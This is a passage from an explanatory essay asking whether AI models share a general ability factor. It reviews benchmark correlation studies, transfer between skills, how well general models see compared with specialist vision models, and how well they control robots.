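Krakauer gets λ₁ = 4.50, and 4.50/5 = 90%. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, r, the share would be

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five benchmarks with no correlation at all would therefore still give a factor of 20%. To reach 90%, each pair would need a correlation of about 0.88, which is far above the 0.2 to 0.4 that links intelligence with chess or faces in people. (The other two studies used somewhat different methods, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable.)

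Krakauer thinks the factor has begun to weaken. He grouped the models into four release periods and repeated the calculation for each, leaving out the science benchmark.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
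| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to developers all taking the same approach, which was to train bigger networks on more text. After that they began to specialise. Some built models that reason at length before answering, and others tuned their models for code or gave them tools.

The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked his main results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, to see how large a factor chance alone would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, about one shuffle in twenty produced 64% or more. That would happen more often with only four models, so the benchmarks may be unrelated in the last period, though they may also be as closely linked as ever. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't apply the shuffling test to this period and that the result is only descriptive.

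The correlations could also have fallen without any change in how the models' abilities are related. By late 2024 the best models were scoring above 90% on some of these benchmarks. When nearly every model gets nearly everything right, the remaining differences in scores are largely noise, which lowers the correlations.

With all five benchmarks, Krakauer finds that the figure fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. This is better evidence because in both periods the factor is clearly larger than chance would produce, but seven models per period are too few to measure the change precisely.

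Krakauer also reports that after he removes the common factor, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that ability at some tasks comes at the expense of others. But removing the factor almost guarantees negative correlations. The factor is nearly the same as a model's average score, and subtracting the average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation would have to be −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative, such as competition mathematics with science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

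### What the common factor might be

Language models evidently differ in something that affects many scores at once, but it needn't be an ability to reason. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Language models also get better at almost everything from one year to the next, so their scores on different tasks could correlate for a similar reason.

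Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line through time to each benchmark and subtracting the score it predicted for each model's release date. The dates accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. What was left still had an average correlation of 0.71, which the formula turns into a factor of

(1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 ≈ 77%.

So models that were ahead of their time on one benchmark were usually ahead on the others too.

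Models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in the network. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a large public collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in for size. When he included size separately in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining capabilities also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the capabilities estimated by an existing method, which uses a summary of benchmark scores in place of size.

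The factor may still be interesting. A bigger network may reason better, and that may help it on every task, much as Yudkowsky thinks better machinery helped humans with both sailing and smithing. But a bigger network can also store more of its training data, which would raise its scores on medicine and law together even if the two had nothing in common.

Shared data could have the same effect. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which include textbooks, computer code and exam answers. A developer who gathers more text of every kind will tend to get a model that is better at every task. Developers also work to improve their scores on the benchmarks people will judge them by. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "artificial general achievement" because they found little evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar problems.

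A factor also summarises only the tests included in the analysis. Benchmark designers tend to write a huge number of questions in the hope of covering a skill. MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark in Krakauer's set, has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, objects that nobody can prove a set of questions represents all of a skill like reasoning, because the situations that call for it are endless. Krakauer's five main benchmarks all consist of text, so a factor of 90% is no evidence about whether a model that reasons well could control a robot to put a cup on a shelf.

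Even among text tasks, skill at one doesn't always predict skill at another. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on programming and scores on a harder test of general knowledge, though few models had scores on both.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models text and image versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But for one test, in which the model chooses the missing piece of a visual pattern, the correlation was only 0.09. Psychologists regard these puzzles as a standard measure of how well people reason about new problems, so this would be a striking difference between models and people if it held up. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

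### Is there a single scale?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale of intelligence exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Expressing that as one number would require sorting all possible tasks into types, giving each type a weight and combining the results. Equally reasonable ways of doing this could give the same system very different scores.

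They think seeing, grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotions all take intelligence, but that grouping these abilities with solving verbal puzzles is our choice. They also reject human abilities as a neutral standard, since a dolphin could just as fairly criticize us for how badly we do in the sea. They expect AI systems to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside surprising failures, and never to be humanlike overall.

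Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models and found that, for eight of them, the versions of the tests that were hard for people weren't especially hard for the model, and in some cases were easier. But the results of the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another's. If this trend continued, better models would become more like people, at least on tests like these.

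A defender of a single scale can reply that the choice of weights hardly matters if abilities are closely correlated. Suppose there are ten benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of 0.75. One researcher rates models by their average on five of the benchmarks, and another uses the other five. The two have no benchmark in common, but the correlation between their ratings is

0.75 / ((1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5) = 0.75 / 0.80 ≈ 0.94.

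If every pair had a correlation of only 0.1, the same calculation would give 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36, and a model's rating would depend heavily on who chose the tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that correlations are weak. Among language models doing text tasks, the correlations are strong, so one number is a decent summary.

The reply is much weaker for a wider range of machines and tasks. If Krakauer had included Deep Blue and a self-driving car's software, and added chess and driving tests, many of his correlations would have fallen sharply. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car can't make a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its camera.

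If one model beats another at every task, we can rank it higher without deciding how much weight each task gets. We can't do this when comparing Armstrong's AI with people, because it has better social skills but is worse at controlling a robot arm. Whether it counts as more intelligent than a person depends on the weights, but we don't need to choose them to ask how easily it could learn to use the arm. A system could have high general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense even if its present skills were very uneven.

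### Training on one subject and testing on another

To find out whether one skill helps with another, researchers have to train a model on the first and see whether the second improves. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere did this with computer code in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). Models that had code in their initial training data did up to 8.2% better at reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% better on general knowledge than models trained only on text. Learning to program seems to help a little with tasks that involve no programming.

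In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Versions that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other things. Other versions learned by reinforcement, trying their own solutions while training strengthened whatever led to correct answers, and their improvement carried over well to other domains.

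This is a better result than Sala and Gobet found for chess lessons in children, and it shows that transfer depends on how a model learns as well as on what it learns. But Qwen3-14B's earlier training had already included an enormous amount of text about science and programming. Practice at mathematics may have helped it use that material better by training it to work step by step and check for mistakes.

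A second 2025 study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, fits that explanation. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in six domains. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but they needed training in the domain itself to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables. The researchers think this is because models see much more mathematics, code and science in their initial training than material from the other three domains.

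If they are right, reasoning practice helps most where a model already has plenty of relevant knowledge. It would help less with controlling a new robot arm, since text contains very little about how hard to squeeze a cup. All six domains were also text tasks, and even logic puzzles, which are much closer to mathematics than gripping is, needed their own training.

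## How well do general AI models recognise images?

Armstrong gave image recognition and control of a robot body as examples of skills that a socially gifted AI might lack. General-purpose models can now recognise images fairly well. Someone can photograph the contents of a fridge, ask a chatbot what to cook and get a sensible answer. However, the models learned to do this from enormous numbers of pictures, not by reasoning alone.

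Specialist models could recognise images before general models could. In 2012, a year before Armstrong's post, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to name the main object in a photograph. They had trained it on about 1.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Other researchers soon switched to networks of this type. AlexNet could only label pictures, so it couldn't state facts about the things it recognised, such as that cats chase mice.

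### From pixels to words

A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector and uses the vectors to predict what comes next. To make it handle pictures, developers usually add an image encoder, a second network that turns a picture into vectors as well. A typical one works like this:

1. It cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide and 16 high.
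2. It turns each patch into a vector. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch starts as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
3. It passes the vectors through many layers that combine information from different patches. By the end, the vector for a curved white strip may reflect the fact that the strip is the handle of a cup.
4. A small connecting network converts the results into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question.

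During training, developers give the system pictures with accompanying text, such as captions, and adjust it to make the right words more probable. For a caption with the words w₁, w₂ and so on, training reduces

−Σ log p(wₜ | picture, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

If the next word is "cat" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, that word adds about 2.3 to the total. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.1.

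Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, built its Qwen3-VL models to accept a mix of text, pictures and video. In the sample code for a 2026 successor, Qwen provides a photograph and asks, "What animal is on the candy?"

Models learn the visual part of the skill from pictures. CLIP, an influential image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with text from the internet, over 300 times as many pictures as AlexNet had, though nobody had to sort them by hand. A person looking at one every second without sleeping would need more than twelve years to see them all.

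Once the system has recognised a cat, it can use what its language model learned about cats from text to answer many questions that AlexNet couldn't.

### Boxes, outlines and distances

Seeing involves more than naming what is in a picture. A robot picking up a cup also needs to detect where the cup's edges are, how far away it is and which way its surfaces face. Engineers have built specialist models for each of these tasks. These models output outlines or maps of distances, while most language models output only text.

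In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss university EPFL compared general AI models with specialist vision models. They split each visual task into many small questions that a general model could answer in words, a method they call prompt chaining. To put a box around a sheep, the model first lists the objects in the picture. A program then divides the picture into a three-by-three grid, and the model identifies which squares contain part of the sheep. The program discards the other squares, and the process repeats on what is left until the box fits closely.

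To estimate distances, the program divides the picture into small regions of similar colour and texture. It prompts the model to pick the farther region in each of many pairs, then combines the answers to rank all the regions by distance. It uses a similar method to estimate the direction each surface faces.

GPT-4o scored 17.7 out of 100 on a lenient measure when asked directly for the coordinates of each box, and 60.6 when asked the chain of many small questions instead. Whether we judge that it had this skill therefore depends partly on how much help we allow in the test.

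The chain also limits how well any model can do, because its grid squares and regions are coarse. Ramachandran and his colleagues therefore tested specialist models with the same procedure.

| Task | Measure | Best general model | Best specialist | Specialist with the same limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object | Correct answers | 77% (GPT-4o) | 91% | Not applicable |
| Drawing boxes around objects | Average precision, out of 100 | 32 (GPT-4o) | 80 | 52 |
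| Labelling every pixel | Overlap with the right answer | 45% (GPT-4o) | 66% | 61% |
| Outlining the object at a given point | Overlap with the right answer | 59% (GPT-4o) | 81% | 72% |
| Saying which of two regions is farther | Correct answers | 74% (o4-mini) | Not measured | 94% |
| Judging which way surfaces face | Average correlation with the truth | 0.43 (o4-mini) | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Overlap is the area that the model's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together. Suppose a cup fills 100 pixels, and a model marks 60 of them plus 20 pixels of table. The overlap is 60/120, or 50%.

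Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the general models did respectably on every task but never came close to the best specialists. In some tasks, the chain accounts for much of the gap. GPT-4o scored 48 points less than the best specialist at drawing boxes, but the specialist lost 29 points when it had to use the chain. GPT-4o also did slightly better than 4M-21, a less specialised vision model, when both used the chain.

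The general models were better at recognising what things are than at judging shape and distance. On a scale where 0% is the score with a blank picture and 100% is the score of a specialist with the same limits, GPT-4o reached 74% at labelling pixels, while the best general model reached only about 50% at comparing distances. Some models mixed up left-facing and right-facing surfaces. When given a blank picture, models tended to answer that the upper parts were farther away, which is a sensible guess for outdoor scenes.

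The models also did well on photographs that appeared online after their release, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the test pictures. But all the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the gap today.

### Puzzles for small children

Models have failed more recent tests in ways that are harder to attribute to the method. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles of the kinds found in children's textbooks and tests of visual development. A model might have to trace a tangled line from an apple core to the right bin, find two identical patterns or count a stack of blocks. Hardly any require knowledge or difficult language.

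Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the puzzles. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. About a third of the puzzles were multiple choice, so if each of those had four options, a model that guessed would get about 9% overall.

Chen and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro gets 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. They also cite earlier research in which a model got 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures, so a high score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises images well.

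Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also attempted 20 of the puzzles. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. This comparison is less reliable than the full test with adults, because each puzzle was worth five percentage points and all the children came from one school population.

A second test found a smaller gap. In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with children aged six and seven on ten types of simple visual task. The children averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 averaged 67.3. Larger models weren't consistently better. Both studies found a large gap, though its size depends on which puzzles the researchers choose.

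Chen and colleagues think language causes much of the trouble. People can compare two shapes directly, while a model seems to describe each shape in words and then compare the descriptions, which loses detail. In one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote out the route of each line but switched lines at a crossing, so it matched a plastic cup to the wrong bin.

Putting shapes into words doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because models that draw their answers also did badly. The researchers tested image generators on 280 of the puzzles, and the best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved only 18.3% and none of the mazes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that answer in words, because the puzzles and marking differed and an image generator may see the answer but fail to draw it.

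These results show how uneven the models' vision was in late 2025. They are also a good example of Moravec's paradox, because the models could answer university-level questions but couldn't reliably follow a line. Companies have since released newer models, which may do much better.

### The gap to specialists in 2026

Newer general models beat specialists at some tasks. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, September 2026) tested 20 models. When counting objects in a picture, Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong by an average of 4.4 objects, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7 and GPT-5.4 by 8.6, while CountGD++, a specialist counting model, was wrong by 16.7.

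The researchers think the specialist model did badly because many of the objects were unlike those in its training data. The general models had seen a much wider variety of things, and probably a lot of material about counting. But they occasionally made very large mistakes in crowded pictures.

Most of the study concerned image generators, which people normally use to make or edit pictures. Without training the generators further, the researchers asked them to repaint a photograph with the target object in white and everything else in black, or with nearer things brighter.

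| Task | Measure | Best image generator | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining things in manga | Overlap (higher is better) | 56% | 18% |
| Outlining things in paintings | Overlap (higher is better) | 83% | 76% |
| Outlining an object from a description that requires reasoning | Overlap (higher is better) | 70% | 63% |
| Outlining an object from a simple description | Overlap (higher is better) | 71% | 79% |
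| Judging distances in indoor photographs | Average error (lower is better) | 11.2% | 4.5% |

The last row leaves out one generator, Qwen-Edit-2511, because its developers had included distance maps in its training. For a wall four metres away, an error of 11.2% is about 45 centimetres and one of 4.5% is 18 centimetres. Specialists are therefore still much better at judging distances in ordinary photographs, though generators are better with unusual pictures. The specialist that did best with simple descriptions had also trained on that benchmark.

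Specialists are also much faster. On the same kind of chip, one specialist estimated distances in 828 pictures a minute, while Qwen-Edit-2511 processed 1.5. At 40 seconds a picture, even a perfectly accurate generator would be too slow to guide a robot arm towards a falling cup.

A small amount of extra training can close much of the gap in accuracy. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original type of data, with a few examples of visual tasks mixed in. The resulting model, Vision Banana, narrowly beat the specialist Depth Anything 3 at judging distances. It also beat SAM 3, a leading specialist in outlining objects, on several tests where neither model had trained on pictures from the test's dataset. It remained about as good as before at making and editing pictures.

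In three of the four outlining tests, Vision Banana did worse than models trained on the relevant image collection. On street scenes, for example, it scored 69.9%, while the best of these models scored 84.2%. A developer who needs to recognise only one type of scene may still want a specialist model, but its advantage shrinks or disappears on other types of scene.

Di and colleagues found that none of the untuned generators could reliably judge which way surfaces face. Some produced maps that looked plausible but were entirely wrong. After its extra training, Vision Banana had an average error of 18.9 degrees, slightly less than the best specialist's 19.6 degrees. Nano Banana Pro lacked a usable form of this skill but could learn it without losing its other skills.

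Gabeur and colleagues infer that the model had already learned the necessary geometry from making pictures and only needed to learn how to present its answers. This seems plausible, since they used little visual-task data relative to picture-making data. They don't say exactly how much effort the original training saved compared with starting afresh, and outsiders can't inspect the model's full training data.

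*Iris-Z* (2026) claims that its model, a single image generator, can judge distances better than specialist models and still make pictures from text. If other researchers confirm this, judging distance will no longer be a clear example of a task that needs a separate model.

### Did better reasoning improve sight?

In most of this progress, one kind of visual training helps with another. But answering Armstrong's question requires evidence that better reasoners see better or learn to see more easily.

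Ramachandran and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and o3 were slightly better than GPT-4o at most recognition tasks and much better at geometric ones. Reasoning may help with geometry because a model can work out that a chair is nearer than a wall if the chair hides part of it, even if the model judges distance poorly.

But o4-mini, the best model in the main test at comparing distances, named only 56% of objects correctly, far fewer than GPT-4o. Making it reason for longer didn't consistently help. The reasoning models may have had different visual training from the others, so their advantage in geometry may not have come entirely from reasoning.

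In *BabyVision*, reasoning helped only a little. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% in its reasoning version and 19.5% in its ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models for programming at the time, did no better than a Qwen3-VL model with only four billion parameters, which scored 14.6%. These results are quite strong evidence for Armstrong's view that a system can be excellent at reasoning and poor at a basic perceptual skill.

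Relevant visual data seems to matter more. Qwen-Edit-2511, the generator that had trained on distance maps, had an average error of 5.6% on the indoor photographs, about half that of any other untuned generator. It also beat the specialists on two other sets of pictures. But it was far worse than the Nano Banana models at outlining objects from descriptions, and it couldn't complete the counting task.

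Armstrong was therefore right that good reasoning doesn't automatically bring sight. Developers had to train models on enormous collections of pictures, which was a very large job, but many visual skills then came with little or no extra work. Adding sight also doesn't seem to make a model worse at language. Qwen reports that Qwen3-VL outperforms comparable text-only models on some tests of pure text, though that may be due to differences in training.

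A general model can also use a specialist vision program when its own image recognition isn't good enough, so its weaknesses needn't limit the whole system. But general models mostly learned to recognise images under unusually good conditions, because people had put billions of pictures online, many with captions, before anyone wanted to train an AI on them.

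## How well do general AI models control robots?

People have put billions of pictures online, but not billions of robot movements, so developers who want a robot to put cups on shelves usually have to pay people to steer it through the task many times while a computer records every movement. This makes robot control a harder test of Armstrong's question. If general intelligence makes unrelated skills easier to acquire, a model that already understands text and pictures should need far fewer of these demonstrations than one trained from scratch.

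### From pictures to movements

Early systems used language models only for planning. In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, in which a language model broke a job into steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot should first find a rag, rather than a placemat, and then go to the spill. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which was the bigger obstacle, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

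The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could also handle images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. They called the result, RT-2, a vision-language-action model. Models of this type use many of the same components as a chatbot, as Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains, and they work roughly like this:

1. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Many models also receive the current position of each joint.
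2. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors. The language model processes these together with the instruction, as it would to answer a question about a photograph.
3. Instead of a word, the model outputs a movement. For an arm, this can be just seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper, three for how far to turn it and one for whether to open or close it.
4. The robot makes the movement, or a short series of them. The camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

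Each moment of a demonstration pairs a picture and an instruction with the movement that a person chose. Training makes the model's movements more like the person's. A simple method, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, used with small changes, reduces the average of

‖a − â‖² − log p(g).

Here a is the movement the person made, â is the movement the model predicted, and p(g) is the probability the model assigned to the person's gripper action. The second term works like the formula for captions, with the gripper action in place of the next word. Because the two kinds of training are similar, turning a general model into a robot controller takes little new design.

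Speed is more of a problem. RT-2's largest version had 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. A cup that falls off a one-metre shelf hits the floor in less than half a second, which leaves time for two commands at most. Later models are smaller and faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to work out the next second of movement. The largest robot-control models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while the best chatbots may have trillions. Most robots therefore run on models that reason much less well than the best available.

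### Does a better general model make a better controller?

Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba's Qwen team, tested whether it matters which general model developers start from. They took nine openly available models that handle text and images and gave each the same small addition to turn its output into movements. The addition made up less than 1% of the parameters, so differences in control should come mostly from the original models. All nine trained in the same way on the same robot data and worked from a single camera picture. (The study covers 24 models if one counts versions with extra training.)

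The researchers tested the models in three simulators. In Calvin, a model had to complete up to five tasks in a row at a table that looked different from those in its training data. For SimplerEnv, it learned from recordings of a real robot arm and then attempted four simulated tasks, such as picking up a carrot. Libero-Long had ten longer tasks.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed, out of 5) | SimplerEnv (success rate) | Libero-Long (success rate) |
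|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55% | 44% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |

Learning about text and pictures made the models much better at learning to move a robot arm, which is clear evidence of transfer. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B started its robot training from random parameters instead of its pretrained ones, its score on Calvin fell from 4.06 to 1.77 and its success rate in SimplerEnv fell from 47% to 18%. Two other models lost about as much.

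But models that were better at general tasks weren't reliably better at control. The researchers compared each model's control scores with its results on tests such as answering questions about pictures. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-Long. The two smallest models did best on Libero-Long, while the largest did about as well as the rest.

These correlations are very imprecise. With at most nine models, the true correlation for SimplerEnv could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. Each model also made only 96 attempts on SimplerEnv, so chance alone could separate the best and worst of nine equally good models by roughly ten percentage points. The actual gap was 16 points, so there may have been little real difference for general ability to predict. The measure of general ability was also rough, because PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 had results on only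 a few specialised tests, and the researchers marked those results down by their own judgement. Libero-Long is better evidence, since each model made 500 attempts and the two small models led by about eight points.

Zhang and his colleagues also gave some of the models extra practice at skills that seem close to robot control, such as pointing at objects, estimating distances and answering questions about what a robot should do next. None of the seven kinds of practice improved the models' control of robots. Practice on one set of robot questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on such questions by 60%, but its score on Calvin fell from 3.86 to 3.76. This is consistent with Thorndike and Woodworth's findings, as answering questions about a task evidently has little in common with performing it.

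Training the image encoder mattered a great deal. When the researchers kept it fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Calvin fell from 4.06 to 2.82, and PaliGemma 1's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the model's table of word vectors fixed made almost no difference. They conclude that vision, not language, is the bottleneck. But the table only converts words into vectors, and the researchers didn't freeze the much larger network that processes those vectors, so they have less evidence about language than about vision.

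The researchers tested whether unfamiliar computer graphics could explain the problem, since general models learn mostly from photographs. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a robot's movements from real photographs, then kept its image encoder fixed while they trained it as a controller. The model succeeded in 46% of its attempts in SimplerEnv if the encoder had been free to change during the first stage. If the encoder had been fixed then too, the model succeeded in 28%, the same as without the first stage. Since the photographs were real, the encoder must have learned something about control from them, not just about computer graphics. An encoder trained on captions may keep the information needed to name a cup but lose the fine detail needed to grip it. Ramachandran and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their general models were also better at naming things than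 at judging shape and distance.

*VLM4VLA* used no physical robots. Its models were also tiny compared with the best general models, so it can't show whether a far better reasoner would learn to control a robot more easily.

*RoboVista*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, found a closer link. They wrote 474 multiple-choice questions about 39 types of robot task, such as tying surgical knots and removing weeds. Leading general models made many mistakes, but their scores correlated strongly with their performance in experiments with physical robots. In the knot-tying experiment, the model guided the procedure, whereas Zhang's models had to produce every movement. General ability may therefore be a better predictor of how well a model directs a robot than of how well it produces the robot's movements.

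### What a success rate can hide

A success rate measures two abilities together, interpreting the instruction and controlling the robot's movements. To put the red cup on the shelf, a model has to identify the right cup and shelf, then choose movements that lift that cup without dropping it. One model might interpret an unfamiliar instruction correctly because of its general training but exactly repeat arm movements from the demonstrations. Another might ignore the instruction and succeed because the table holds only one plausible object to pick up. Both could get the same score as a model that can handle unfamiliar objects.

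To tell whether a model misunderstood an instruction or lacked the physical skill to carry it out, testers can change one thing at a time. They can use new words for an object the robot has handled before, then familiar words for an object with an unfamiliar weight or shape. If success drops only in the second test, the model understood the instruction but lacked the skill.

Several recent studies have tested robot models by changing the instruction or the picture. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Luo (2026) kept the scene the same and replaced the instruction with an arbitrary noun, an unrelated sentence or an instruction about a different object. The model processed the new words, since they changed its internal predictions, but they only weakly influenced the movement it produced. Its attention could stay on the original object even when the new instruction named another. *LA4VLA* (2026)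 reports a similar weakness in a model that seemed to follow opposite instructions correctly. When the researchers swapped the picture for another of the same scene, the model's movements no longer reliably matched the instructions.

Sometimes the model misunderstands the instruction. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) reports tests of the language models inside robot controllers on ten goals involving a cube, butter and mustard. Qwen3-VL-4B interpreted all ten correctly when the instruction began with the object to move, but only four when it began with the object that marked the destination. In one case, the model put the mustard on the wrong side of a box. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B got all ten right with either wording. Ten goals is a very small test, but a better general model does seem to help with understanding instructions.

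### Planning without hands

Many robotics companies use a language model to plan and a vision-language-action model to carry out the plan. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning on its own by giving language models control of a small wheeled robot, built on the same kind of base as a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot had no arms, so it needed no dexterity. The model could tell it to drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or send a message.

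The robot's job was to deliver butter. It had to find packages near the entrance and use a "keep refrigerated" label and a picture of a snowflake to work out which bag contained the butter. It also had to notice when the customer wasn't at the expected place, and wait for the customer to take the butter before leaving. Three people who didn't know the building steered the robot with the same commands and succeeded 95% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, and GPT-5 succeeded 30% of the time.

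None of the six models dealt properly with the missing customer. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, but turned back and forth for a better view until it lost its bearings. One model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them to warn people.

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained further for use in robots, scored 27%. That is four fewer successes than Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30 attempts. The difference could be due to chance, and Gemini ER may have started from a smaller model, but the extra training didn't produce a large improvement.

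In 2025, these models could already answer difficult questions about science and mathematics, and a lack of dexterity can't explain their failures in *Butter-Bench*. The paper is therefore good evidence for Armstrong's view that a system can reason well in one setting and cope badly in another. However, newer models are much better at directing robots.

### New objects, homes and bodies

The best evidence that general training helps AI models control robots comes from robots that succeed in situations they weren't trained for. In Google's own tests in 2023, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without the same general training in language and images. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in homes where it had never trained, and it could often tidy kitchens and bedrooms.

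Skills can also transfer between robots. The company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold on much smaller, cheaper ones (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other jobs, but its training included no demonstrations of folding with them. The larger arms had to move differently, so the model could not simply copy the motions it had learned.

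In August 2026 a company called Generalist showed its GEN-1.5 model sweeping up blocks with tools it had not been trained to use for that task. Researchers had taught a robot to sweep the blocks into a bowl with a brush (Li, 2026, *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*). When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana against the table and swept with it. When given a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan, then emptied them into the bowl.

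GEN-1.5 can also attempt a new task after one demonstration of three to twelve seconds. A person does the task once with a pair of simple hand-held grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in different places, without further training. Li points out that such a short demonstration can't teach a robot how to grasp things. It can only show the robot what to do, so the model must already have most of the skill. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows.

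That is close to how a person learns a simple new job, but GEN-1.5 acquired its underlying skills from an enormous amount of physical practice, mostly by people. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that he had worried all the generalisation in such systems was coming from language models, with only a little robot training added. He now thinks the physical data contributes a lot. If he is right, learning one physical skill helps with another, much as one kind of visual training helps with another, but this doesn't show that skill at reasoning helps with physical or visual skills.

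Most of these results come from the companies, which choose what to film. There are very few independent tests of the leading American robot models. When Physical Intelligence began offering outside developers access to its latest models in October, it invited them to upload their own data and train the models further for their robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) claims that starting from a general robot model greatly reduces the data and effort needed for a new task, but the company evidently still expects many customers to need some of both.

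### The shortage of robot data

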